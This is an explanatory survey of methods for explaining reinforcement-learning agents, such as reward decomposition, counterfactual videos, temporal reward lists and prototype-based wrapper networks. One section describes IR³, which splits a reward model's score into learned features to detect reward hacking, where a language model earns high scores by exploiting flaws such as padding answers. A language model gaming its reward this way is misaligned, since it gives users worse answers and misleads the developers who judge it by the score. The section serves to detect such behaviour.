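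The other important change is that the MSX uses the agent's predicted values for disadvantages, whereas the 2009 method assumes the worst possible values for any reasons the explanation omits. Juozapaitis and colleagues consider that assumption stricter than necessary and likely to produce longer explanations. For a car, omitting the collision term would mean assuming the full crash penalty at every step, so the term would have to stay even on an empty road. With the predicted values, the collision difference on an empty road is about 0, so the explanation can omit it.

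This makes sense if the aim is to explain the agent, whose preference depends on its own predictions, but it weakens the guarantee. Khan and colleagues could prove that an action was the best in their model, whereas an MSX proves only that the agent's estimates, which may be wrong, favour a₁ over a₂.

### Better than what?

An action in a given state can have several explanations, depending on which rejected action it is compared with. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) gives an example from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires one of three engines, or none, to land a spacecraft. The craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fired the main engine.

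- Compared with the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse, the MSX contained only the landing.
- Compared with firing nothing, it contained only the velocity.
- Compared with the right engine, which had almost the same Q-value, it contained the distance to the target and whether the right leg would land in the target area.

All three explanations are consistent with how the game works, but an engineer who saw only the third might conclude that the agent was ignoring its dangerous speed.

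Lin and colleagues had to extend the MSX for this agent, because its Q-value is not a sum of component values. The agent predicts features of the future that its designer has chosen, such as the change in velocity, and a second network combines them into a Q-value. To divide the gap between two Q-values among the features, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. It moves in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen action and measures how strongly the Q-value responds to each feature along the way. The average response multiplied by the feature's difference is that feature's share:

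Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) = Σ (average response to feature i) × (difference in feature i)

The shares add up to the gap, so the greedy procedure works as before.

Someone still has to pick which rejected action to compare with the chosen one. The runner-up is a common default, but it can be a poor choice when actions are finely graded. The runner-up to firm braking may be slightly softer braking, which few passengers would ask about. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the chosen action with the action that has the highest value for each component alone. For the car, accelerating might have the highest value for progress, and coasting the highest for comfort. These comparisons show what the agent gave up by considering all the components together.

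### Showing what would have happened

An RDX can show that braking avoids 5 points of collision penalty, but not what the collision would have looked like. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, developed COViz, which shows people what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. They tested it with simulated cars on a highway, which were rewarded for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane.

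At each step, COViz saves the simulator's state and forces the car to take a different action, by default its second-best. The car then returns to its usual policy, and COViz records seven steps of this detour. The simulator then restores the saved state and continues with the agent's preferred action. In the video, a red rectangle showing the detour starts on top of the agent's green car and moves away as the two futures diverge. The length is a compromise, because a very short video may not show any difference, while a long one increasingly reflects decisions the car made later.

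The researchers also combined the video with bars showing the component values of both actions. In their user studies, people who saw the video and the bars together did better than people who saw only one of them.

A long drive yields hundreds of such videos, so COViz ranks them. It takes the last state of each future, asks the agent's value estimate how good it is, and calculates the difference:

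importance = |V(last state after the chosen action) − V(last state after the alternative)|

The studies used the four highest-ranked moments for each agent. Amitai and colleagues had also tried ranking moments by the difference between the actions' Q-values, but this worked badly because the car had a strong incentive in those moments to undo the forced action. It returned to its original path so quickly that the two futures looked almost the same.

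Component bars are also limited because a single different action is often easy to reverse. Two Q-values in the same state differ only in the first action, and the small car decides ten times a second. Comparing braking with keeping speed therefore means comparing braking now with keeping speed for a tenth of a second and then following the policy, which would probably brake. The real differences would usually be much smaller than those in the table. A passenger who asks why the car did not just drive on means driving on for longer than a tenth of a second.

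*TalkToAgent* describes a way to explore longer alternatives. A user can ask what would happen if the agent held a different action for a whole interval, and the system simulates the result. The user can also describe a style of behaviour. For a more conservative version, the system moves each new action only part of the way from the previous one towards the agent's own choice:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

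With α below 1 the behaviour changes more gradually, and with α above 1 it becomes more aggressive. A language model chooses α based on the user's wording. It can also write a complete alternative policy, such as a controller that only switches a pump between two settings, for the system to run in place of the agent. The system can split the expected reward by time as well as by component. For the car, this could show that the discomfort of braking comes immediately, while the avoided collision comes three seconds later.

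These comparisons require a simulator. When a rival policy controls the car for the whole trip, the comparison shows the difference in reward between two policies. The agent did not consider the rival policy when it chose to brake, so the comparison can help to judge that decision but does not describe how the agent made it.

### Placing the choice under a goal

Component bars also depend on what the agent will do next, which they do not show. Suppose the small car can deliver a parcel to either of two depots. The road to the left depot goes through roadworks, and the road to the right depot is clear. The bars for turning right show almost no collision penalty. A penalty that low is reasonable if the car is heading for the right depot, but suspicious if it is about to turn round and drive through the roadworks. An engineer who sees only the bars cannot tell which the car will do.

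An observer can see where a hierarchical agent is heading because its upper policy picks an explicit intermediate goal, such as a point on the map. Its lower policy receives this goal as part of its state and chooses the individual moves. The lower policy's reward has separate components, so its component values can be written Q_c(s, g, a), where g is the current goal. The agent can learn these values with drQ as before.

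The engineer sees the goal next to the bars and can check whether the two are consistent. The collision component should affect the choice if the roadworks lie between the car and its goal, but it should hardly matter if they lie in the other direction. The goal alone would not explain why a car briefly moves away from it, but the bars can show that the car is avoiding a large collision penalty.

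To provide this extra information, a designer has to decide what counts as a goal and write a separate reward for reaching each one. The explanation can only include goals of that kind. If the goals are points on a map, for example, the display will not show that the car is going to overtake.

When several objects lie to the left of a robot arm, a small movement to the left could be the start of reaching for any of them. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining only high-level actions. Their robot chooses a point in a camera image and a ready-made skill to carry out there, such as grasping. Each reward component stands for a property that matters to the task, like the colour or shape of the object. The RDX between two objects can then be put into words, for example that the robot chose one over the other because of its colour. In a second task, a flying robot looks for a landing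 site that is flat and away from crowds.

These explanations are easy to understand because an action such as "grasp the purple cube" includes the goal. They leave out how the arm reaches the cube, so if it knocked over a glass on the way, the component values for colour and shape would not explain why.

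## What if the reward does not come in meaningful parts?

The designer must keep the collision penalty separate from the other rewards for an RDX to show that braking avoids a collision. Many agents learn from a reward that isn't divided this way. An Atari game returns only points, a strategy game may give a single reward for winning, and the reward for a language model often comes from a neural network trained on people's preferences.

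Such a reward is easy to divide into numbers that add up to it, but most of these splits are useless. If the car earns 1 point, a program could split it into 0.5 + 0.5 or 1 + 0. It could also use 101 − 100, and the engineer's bar chart would then show a 100-point penalty that the car never received. Researchers therefore need either a criterion for choosing among splits or a different way to explain the Q-value.

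### Learning the parts from play

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, looked for parts that an agent can collect separately. Let π_i be the policy that collects as much as possible of part i, and let U_i(π_j) be the expected discounted amount of part i that an agent collects while following π_j. Their method looks for the split with the highest score:

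score = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)

A decomposition scores higher when each part is worth pursuing, and lower when an agent pursuing one part also collects the others. This rules out splitting every reward in half, because both halves would lead to the same policy. One network assigns each part a percentage of every reward, so the parts always add up to the full reward. A separate DQN for each part learns how to collect it. The program runs all the policies from the same state to compare them fairly, which requires a simulator that can return to saved states.

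On a small grid with a reward in each corner, the method could give each corner its own part, but it did not always do so. One run put all four rewards into a single part, and another put three of them together. These runs scored lower, so Grimm and Singh could train several times and keep the best result.

They then tested the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, splitting the reward into two to eight parts. The network assigned nearly all of almost every reward to a single part. In Seaquest with two parts, the larger share averaged about 99 per cent. But the parts mostly corresponded to areas of the screen. This follows from the objective, since the researchers proved that parts an agent can collect separately must lead it to different states. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, and they clipped the Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, so the results provide little evidence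 about penalties, such as the one for a collision.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to return to saved states. They started from Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. Their network predicts a separate distribution for each part's return, Z₁ and Z₂, and combines them:

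P(total = v) = Σ_a P(Z₁ = a) · P(Z₂ = v − a)

If Z₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Z₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, then the formula gives totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one quarter each. It assumes that the two returns are independent, which is usually false. The researchers knew this, but a version that modelled the dependence performed much worse. The average returns add up correctly whether or not the two returns are independent.

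To keep the parts distinct, training favours parts whose best actions lead to different distributions of total return. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. When the reward was split into two parts, one accounted for most of the reward near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers and refills its oxygen, and the other for most of the reward from sharks. When the shark part alone controlled the submarine, it attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. The full agent also learned faster than Rainbow in the six games the researchers tested.

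This method learns returns, so the rewards have to be calculated afterwards from moves the agent has made. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) learns the rewards directly, so its network can split the reward for any state and action. Each part of the reward should depend on as little of the state as possible, and on information that the other parts do not use. For each part, the network learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each feature that part uses. The training loss combines the error in the predicted total reward with a penalty for large masks and a bonus for masks that differ from each other.

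In one test, an agent moves through a grid where it earns 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. The network received the coordinates of the agent, monster and treasure, along with the total reward, but not the separate rewards for the treasure and the monster. It learned to split the total into two parts, predicting one from the positions of the agent and treasure and the other from the positions of the agent and monster. When the agent reached both at once, the total reward was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

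The splits in Atari games were less clean. In UpNDown, a driving game, jumping on a car earns 2 points and hitting a flag earns 3. In one example of each, the network split the predicted reward into 1.98 and 0.03 for the car, and 0.13 and 2.85 for the flag. In Gopher, the player earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching the gopher. In both published examples of a catch, more than a quarter of the predicted reward went to the part that otherwise covered holes. An engineer who read that part as "filling holes" would misunderstand why the agent was chasing the gopher.

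The *RD2* agent then learns a value for each part using the same update as drQ, so an RDX could use its values directly, although the bars would have no labels.

### Why a learned part may have no name

None of these objectives refers to concepts that people have words for. Applied to driving, Grimm and Singh's method might separate rewards earned in the north of the town from those earned in the south. In Seaquest, the surface part combines divers and oxygen, which matter for different reasons but both involve going to the surface. *RD2* could have trouble separating comfort from fuel use, because both depend heavily on how the car accelerates.

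Even when the parts match real events, their order is arbitrary. Lin, Yang and colleagues point out that swapping two parts gives an equally good solution. In their UpNDown description, the first part covers cars in one example and flags in another. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also learned parts from the total reward in Gopher, and reports that the researchers had to check by hand which part corresponded to the gopher.

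An engineer therefore has to guess what a learned part stands for by looking at when it is active. The guess can be wrong, as with saliency maps, and needs a similar test. If the engineer thinks a part stands for flags, they could remove the flag from the screen and check that the part drops to zero. The designer also has to choose the number of parts in advance, and two parts can't separate three sources of reward.

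### Splitting by time

Time steps already have names. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the single Q-value with a list of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next N steps, plus one last entry for everything later:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_{N−1}] + E[discounted reward from step N onwards]

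The entries add up to the Q-value by linearity of expectation, the same rule that allows a split by component.

In their example, a drone can take a route with four coins worth 1 point each, or a route with nothing until a treasure worth 4. At γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which look similar. The lists do not:

- Coins: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Treasure: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Both routes pay 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

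To train the network, the program picks the next action with the highest total, takes that action's list and moves every entry one place later. Suppose the car has just earned 0.5 points, and the list for the best next action is 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 100, where 100 covers everything from the fourth step on. At γ = 0.99, the new target is:

0.5, 0.99 × 1.0, 0.99 × 0.9, 0.99 × (0.8 + 100)

The entries sum to about 102.2, the same target that ordinary Q-learning would use. Training on the total alone did not work, because nothing in that training pushed the network to place the right reward at the right step.

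Towers and colleagues took DQN agents that other researchers had already trained on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and used each one as a teacher for a new network. The new network first learned from a million steps of the teacher's recorded play, then played for another four million steps itself. An extra term in the loss pulled its choices towards the teacher's. The process took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the new agents ran about 10 per cent slower.

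| Game | Original agent's score | New agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores are for one setting, with 25 separate time steps. They show that the split need not make an agent play worse, but the result is a new agent, whose predictions do not necessarily explain the old one. The evidence that the predictions are accurate is also limited. Towers and colleagues plotted the error between the new agents' total Q-values and the original agents' Q-values and found that the two became close, but this does not test the predicted timing. A list that put every reward five steps too late could still have the right total. A better test would record when the rewards arrive and compare them with the list.

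The lists look plausible. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. Rewards in these games count as 0 or 1 during training, so each expected reward can also be read as a probability. The next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps, as expected when the exact timing is uncertain. In Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, and after that the two lists were the same. The lists showed that an agent that waited would simply fire a moment later, which the two Q-values alone could not show.

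But a list of times does not show what the rewards are for. At the small car's crossing, a benefit three seconds after braking could come from either the avoided collision or the gentler turn. Towers and colleagues suggest splitting the reward by both component and time, but that again requires named components.

Looking further ahead also requires a longer list, since 40 steps cover only four seconds for the small car. The method can group several steps into one entry. Twenty entries of five steps each would cover ten seconds, but with less exact timing.

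### Predicting named features of the future

Designers can also leave the reward whole and name other things about the future, as Lin, Lam and Fern did for their Lunar Lander agent. In their design, an embedded self-prediction model, the Q-value comes from the agent's predictions about these features:

Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …, F_n(s, a))

Here F_i is the expected discounted sum of feature i under the agent's policy, and C is the second network, the combiner. Reward decomposition is the special case where the features are reward components and C adds them up.

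The two networks learn from the same experience, but the feature network learns to predict the features and the combiner learns the Q-value from the reward. The combiner's errors never change the feature network. If they did, training could replace the output labeled "velocity" with some other number that improves the Q-value, and the label would become false.

The feature predictions depend on the policy, which depends on the Q-values, which depend on the feature predictions. Lin, Lam and Fern proved that a version using tables converges to the best policy despite this circularity, if the features carry enough information and the frozen copy used for targets changes rarely enough. Like the proof for drQ, this one does not cover neural networks.

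The hardest test was Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2 with thousands of possible actions and a reward only for winning or losing. That reward can't be split by source, so the designers chose 17 features, including the damage that each type of soldier would do to each base and how the game would end. The agent learned to win nearly every game against its training opponent. A network with the same structure but no training on the features failed to learn, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 unlabelled numbers.

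The researchers also checked the feature predictions by simulating what happened next, which is a more direct method than the one Towers and colleagues used. The errors were small by the end of training in all three test games.

The explanations were useful when the agent failed. The Tug of War agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent after buying only one building at its bottom base, though it had enough money to defend the base. The explanation showed that the agent expected more buildings to protect the base but gave more weight to the damage it could do in the top lane if it saved the money. Lin, Lam and Fern think the agent made this mistake because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

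The designer has to supply the features, and a bad choice can make the explanation useless even if the agent still plays well. If the only feature were the reward itself, the agent could still learn a good policy, but the explanation would be a single number again. Lin, Lam and Fern argue that many simulators already contain suitable variables and that the effort is worthwhile where people need explanations. This is convincing for a driving simulator, which tracks speeds and distances anyway. For an agent that learns from camera images alone, someone would first have to build a way to measure the features.

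### Finding what each part depends on

Suppose the car's collision value is −6. An engineer may want to know whether that comes from the van, the pedestrian or something irrelevant in the picture. *Causal State Distillation* adds a mask for each reward component to show which parts of the state that component depends on.

It sets several conditions for a good mask. The mask should let through enough information to predict the component's reward (sufficiency) but as little as possible overall (sparsity), and masks for different components should share little information (orthogonality). The encoder should also ignore changes in parts of the image that cannot affect the reward, such as the score display. It is therefore trained to produce nearly the same features after those parts are disturbed.

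When the researchers drew saliency maps for an ordinary reward-decomposition agent in Gopher, the map for the ground component highlighted the score display. The score changes because the agent has filled a hole, so the map highlighted an effect of the reward as if it were a cause.

The paper tests two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask uses the masks to predict rewards and learns the reward components from the total reward, much as *RD2* does. Q-Mask starts with known reward components, and the agent must choose its actions using only what the masks let through. In Gopher, R-Mask highlighted the player and the gopher, while a similar network without masks highlighted a passing bird. In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask learned separate masks for ghosts, energy pills and dots.

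The researchers measured R-Mask's fidelity by comparing the actions chosen from the masked state with those chosen from the full state. They also tested a "Lite" version without the sparsity and orthogonality conditions.

| Game | R-Mask fidelity | R-Mask Lite fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 65.8% | 88.2% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks that were supposed to be cleaner removed information that the agent needed in about a third of its decisions. The rewards in that game depend on each other because eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. A ghost mask that ignores the pills therefore misses part of what makes a ghost valuable. Rewards in driving are also linked, since a wet road affects both comfort and the risk of a collision.

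Q-Mask gives stronger evidence of what the agent uses, because the agent sees only what the masks let through. But its masks in Ms. Pac-Man closed almost completely, and it scored about a third less than its Lite version. The tests also don't fully justify the name "causal". The researchers intervened on features such as the score display, but they found the remaining factors mainly by testing what predicts the reward. A factor that predicts reward in the training games does not necessarily cause the agent's action.

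### Having a language model rewrite the reward code

Some rewards have meaningful parts that are hidden in the code. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to rewrite the code so that it returns these parts separately. The paper tests this on four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps to keep the water in two of the tanks at set levels. The original reward function returns one number, but its formula contains an error for each of the two water levels and a penalty for sudden changes to the pumps. The rewritten function should return all three terms.

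The system then runs the new code. If the code crashes, a second language model, the debugger, reads the error message and suggests a fix to the first. Once the code runs, an evaluator model is supposed to check whether it does what the user asked, but the evaluator's published instructions cover only code for alternative policies.

The failure counts in *TalkToAgent* also cover only requests for alternative policies. The researchers tested ten of these requests, repeated the experiment seven times, and allowed up to ten attempts at each request. The debugger reduced both attempts and failures. The paper gives no error rate for rewritten reward code. Its headline accuracy of about 97 per cent is for a different task, picking the right explanation tool for a question.

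An engineer could easily check on recorded steps that the new parts add up to the old total. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign but not swapped names, because the total stays the same if the code labels the first tank's error as the second's. To catch swapped names, the engineer could change the level in one tank and see which part of the reward changes.

The method cannot help when the code has no useful terms to find. For example, rewriting a function that returns 1 for a win will not split that reward into meaningful parts.

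### When the reward is itself a network

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, a neural network that has learned from people's preferences to score responses. Its behaviour comes from millions of learned weights, so its code contains no list of reward terms to recover. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a score into internal features to find reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, for example by writing longer answers instead of better ones.

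They assume that the original reward model is unavailable and first build a substitute. For each prompt, they take one response from the language model after this training and four from the same model before it. The substitute network learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. The researchers then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the substitute's last layer is linear, its score also splits into a sum:

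reward ≈ Σ_i ω_i f_i + constant

Here f_i is how active feature i is, and ω_i is how much the feature raises or lowers the score. If an answer scores 3.0, the engineer might find that 1.2 comes from a feature for answering the question, 1.5 from a feature for repeating it, and 0.3 from a constant.

As with the learned parts in Atari games, someone has to name the features. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model, the passages that activated each feature most and asked it to describe what they had in common. To find features linked to reward hacking, they needed labelled examples of it, and looked for features that contributed unusually much to those examples' scores. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. They estimate that 100 to 500 labelled examples are enough, but the method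 still requires knowing what kind of hacking to look for.

The substitute also matches the original reward imperfectly. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even with unlimited data, the method could not recover a constant that the original adds to the score of every response to the same prompt, though that constant does not affect which response is better.

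The bigger difference is that *IR³* divides the score of a finished response among features, whereas reward decomposition predicts how much reward of each kind will follow from an action. A feature for restating points can show why a finished answer scored well, but not what score the model could expect when it chose the first word. Since the feature contributions add up to the score, a developer could in principle treat each one as a reward component and train a critic to predict it, though Beigi and colleagues don't do this.

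## How does comparison with prototype states explain an action?

A prototype explanation consists of example states and a number measuring how closely the current state resembles each one. It does not use the reward, so it works even when the reward has no meaningful parts.

The idea comes from image recognition. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of photographs from its training data. It turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch. It also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new photograph and converts the distance into a similarity score. In one example, a sparrow's head scored 3.954 against the head of its own species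 and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A weighted sum of all the scores then determines the species.

During training, one term in the loss pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph, a step called *projection*. This avoids a problem with an earlier design, which used a separate network to draw its prototypes and produced drawings that did not look realistic.

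*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final step is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the comparisons with prototypes, and the prototypes are meaningful parts of real data. ProtoPNet cannot decide without these comparisons, whereas someone can draw a saliency map after a network has decided.

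### PW-Net: replacing the agent's last layer

Kenny and colleagues applied this idea to trained agents with the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net. It is a *wrapper network*, a small interpretable network on top of a trained agent's encoder. The encoder is the part of the agent that turns a raw state into a vector of internal features. In a typical agent, one linear layer then turns those features into an action:

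agent's output = Y · f(s) + b

Here f is the encoder, s is the state, and Y and b are the learned weights of the last layer. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer with comparisons. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, a 2023 workshop paper that extends PW-Net, set out the calculation:

1. The encoder turns the current state into features, z = f(s). It is frozen, so training the wrapper never changes it.
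2. For each action i and each of that action's prototypes j, a small projection network h turns the features into a new vector, z_ij = h_ij(z).
3. The wrapper measures the squared distance d² between z_ij and the prototype's vector p_ij, and converts it into a similarity:

 similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

4. It multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight and adds up the results for each action:

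 output for action i = Σ_j W′_ij × similarity_ij

The similarity formula comes from ProtoPNet. It uses the natural logarithm, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when the state matches the prototype exactly.

The prototype's vector comes from an example state that a person has chosen. The program passes this state through the same encoder and projection as the current state, so the two vectors are comparable. Each prototype has its own projection, so different comparisons can use different information. For example, the curve of the road could largely determine the comparison with a sharp bend but have no effect on the comparison with a pedestrian example.

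Suppose the small car has a single pedal command, where positive values accelerate and negative values brake. The engineer chooses two prototypes, "pedestrian about to cross" with a weight of −1 and "clear road ahead" with a weight of +1. At the crossing, the squared distance is 0.1 to the pedestrian example and 4 to the clear road. With ε small enough to ignore, the similarities are:

pedestrian: log(1.1 / 0.1) = log 11 ≈ 2.40

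clear road: log(5 / 4) = log 1.25 ≈ 0.22

The command is (−1 × 2.40) + (1 × 0.22), or about −2.2, so the car brakes. The explanation consists of the two example states and their scores, and anyone can check the sum.

Real controls have limits, so for a racing game in which steering runs from −1 to 1, Borzillo and colleagues pass the sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into that range. Tanh would turn −2.2 into almost −1, which is nearly full braking.

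The similarity score rises steeply near a prototype. Reducing d² from 4 to 1 raises it only from 0.22 to 0.69, but reducing d² from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 2.40 to 4.62. One close match can therefore outweigh several loose ones. The score never falls below zero, so a prototype can count against an action only through a negative weight. If a state is far from both examples, both scores are near zero, and so is the command. The car would then coast, as it would if the state were equally close to both examples. The engineer needs to see the scores as well as the command to distinguish these cases.

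The scores are not component values, so a similarity of 2.40 to the pedestrian example does not mean that braking saves 2.40 points.

### What a person sets and what the wrapper learns

In the racing game, the designers defined four concepts before training: left turn, right turn, accelerate and brake. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the code's documentation, describes a state that most closely resembles both the left-turn and acceleration examples. In that state, the wrapper steers left and accelerates at the same time.

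The designers also set the weights, which then stay fixed. ProtoPNet starts with similar weights, 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species, but later adjusts them to improve its accuracy. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023) explain that they didn't allow this in their version of PW-Net because a wrapper that learned the weights might link one prototype to several unwanted actions. The pedestrian example could then contribute to acceleration as well as braking, and its picture would no longer explain either.

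Only the projections are left to learn. Xiong and colleagues give the training procedure in full:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. For a batch of recorded states, calculate the wrapper's actions.
3. Measure how far these are from the agent's actions.
4. Adjust the projections to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The prototype vectors also change during training because they pass through the same projections, but the example states stay the same. After training, the program stores the final vectors so that it does not have to recalculate them at every step.

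What counts as similar therefore depends on training. If the agent brakes in a certain state, the projections have to bring that state closer to the braking example or move it further from the acceleration example, regardless of how similar the states look to a person. Because the encoder is frozen, the projections can only use distinctions already present in the agent's features. They cannot separate a pedestrian from a lamp post, for example, if the features do not distinguish the two.

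Xiong and colleagues used the method to run a solar power station with a battery and a hydrogen store. Electrolysis turns surplus electricity into hydrogen, and fuel cells turn it back. They wrote one prototype for each of four operations. The example for charging the battery has low electricity prices, plenty of sun and an empty battery, while the one for discharging has high prices, little sun and a full battery. The battery's power is simply the first similarity minus the second:

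battery power = similarity to "charge" − similarity to "discharge"

An operator who asks why the battery is charging can compare the prices, sunlight and battery level in both examples with the current ones. The method suits this case because the examples contain only a few quantities, each obviously connected to profit. A street scene contains far more, and the engineer has to guess which parts of the example matter.

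The wrapper does not have to match the agent perfectly. In the Atari game Pong, Borzillo and colleagues found that PW-Net reproduced the original agent's actions with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Xiong and colleagues wanted some divergence because they aimed to create a new policy based on the human examples. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) likewise describes the original agent as an additional source of guidance that the wrapper need not completely imitate. Such differences can be harmless, for instance when two actions are about equally good, and in most tests wrapped agents have earned about as much reward as the originals.

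### ProtoX: learning prototypes from recordings

PW-Net requires access to the agent's network. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) developed *ProtoX*, which needs only recordings of what the agent did. They tested it on agents playing Pong, the submarine game Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros. For each game, they recorded 30,000 states, each made up of the last few screen frames, and the action the agent took in each state.

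ProtoX can't use the agent's encoder, so it has to train its own. The researchers wanted this encoder to give similar vectors to states that look similar, but had no labels showing which ones do. They used time instead, because two frames a moment apart usually look alike. Training works with four states at once:

- the *anchor* s, for example Mario in mid-jump over a hole
- a *positive* state s⁺, close to the anchor in time and with the same action, such as Mario slightly further along in the jump
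- a *near negative* s⁻, close in time but with a different action, such as Mario still running just before the jump
- a *far negative* s⁻⁻, from a much earlier or later part of the game

Write D for the squared distance between the vectors of two states. The loss is:

loss = max(D(s, s⁺) − D(s, s⁻) + m₁, 0) + max(D(s, s⁺) − D(s⁻, s⁻⁻) + m₂, 0)

The numbers m₁ and m₂ are margins. The first part of the loss is zero when the near negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least m₁. Suppose m₁ is 1, the positive is at a squared distance of 2, and the near negative is at 2.5. The first part is then 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so training pushes the near negative away until its squared distance reaches 3. The second part does the same for the distance between the two negatives.

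The researchers also train the encoder so that another network can reconstruct each state's image from its vector, which stops the encoder from discarding most of the image. They then freeze the encoder.

The assumption that moments far apart in time look different suits Mario better than Pong. Mario runs through a level, so the same screen rarely appears twice. In Pong, the ball and paddles can return to almost the same positions a minute later, and the loss may then push apart two states that look nearly identical.

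### Visual similarity and scenario similarity

An encoder trained this way groups states mostly by appearance. Ragodos and colleagues took a state in which Mario jumps over a hole and found that the 30 recorded states with the closest vectors all also showed him jumping over a hole. This *visual similarity* is useful because a person can see at once why the states belong together.

In the game, the agent makes Mario jump over both holes and green pipes, even though they look quite different. Ragodos and colleagues call this *scenario similarity*, and define a scenario as a collection of states in which the agent took the same action for similar reasons. Conversely, two almost identical frames can belong to different scenarios if the agent starts its jump between them.

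To capture scenarios, ProtoX adds a linear layer, A, after the frozen encoder. This layer learns from the agent's actions and can move the pipe closer to the hole. Left unrestricted, it could also place states together that have nothing visible in common, which would make the explanations baffling. The training loss therefore includes a penalty:

isometry penalty = ‖AᵀA − I‖²

An *isometry* is a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation. If the layer is an isometry, AᵀA equals the identity matrix I and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as the layer stretches or shrinks distances, so the layer can rearrange the states only moderately.

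When the researchers repeated the test with the extra layer, the 30 states closest to the jump over a hole included jumps over a green pipe. A perfect isometry would have left the list of closest states unchanged. The layer therefore helps only by departing from isometry, which the penalty discourages, so the designer has to choose how strong to make the penalty.

ProtoX receives the agent's actions but not its reasons. It can learn that the agent jumps at both the pipe and the hole, but a person has to supply the idea that it jumps for a similar reason, because both are obstacles. The small car brakes for pedestrians, red lights and sharp bends, and the recordings label all of these as braking, though an engineer would want to keep them apart. ProtoX can separate them because it learns several prototypes for each action, and a state needs to be close to only one of them. However, the resulting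 groups are not guaranteed to match the ones an engineer has in mind.

### From prototypes to evidence

ProtoX starts with the same number of prototypes for every action and learns their vectors during training. Its similarity formula differs from PW-Net's:

similarity = exp(−0.05 × distance)

The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. ProtoX then calculates an *evidence* score for each action, which is a weighted sum of the similarity scores for all the prototypes, including those that belong to other actions. It learns the weights, which can be negative. It predicts that the agent will take the action with the most evidence.

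Suppose Mario is running towards a pipe, and the distances to three prototypes are 2, 10 and 14. In this invented example, the similarities and weights are:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for jumping | Weight for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping over a pipe | 0.9 | 10 | −5 |
| Jumping over a hole | 0.6 | 8 | −4 |
| Running on open ground | 0.5 | −4 | 12 |

The evidence for jumping is 9 + 4.8 − 2 = 11.8, and the evidence for running is −4.5 − 2.4 + 6 = −0.9, so ProtoX predicts a jump. In a real example from Ragodos and colleagues, Mario stood in front of a pipe, and jumping to the right had the most evidence, 27.8. The most relevant prototypes showed a pipe, a hole and a brick marked with a question mark, which Mario can hit from below.

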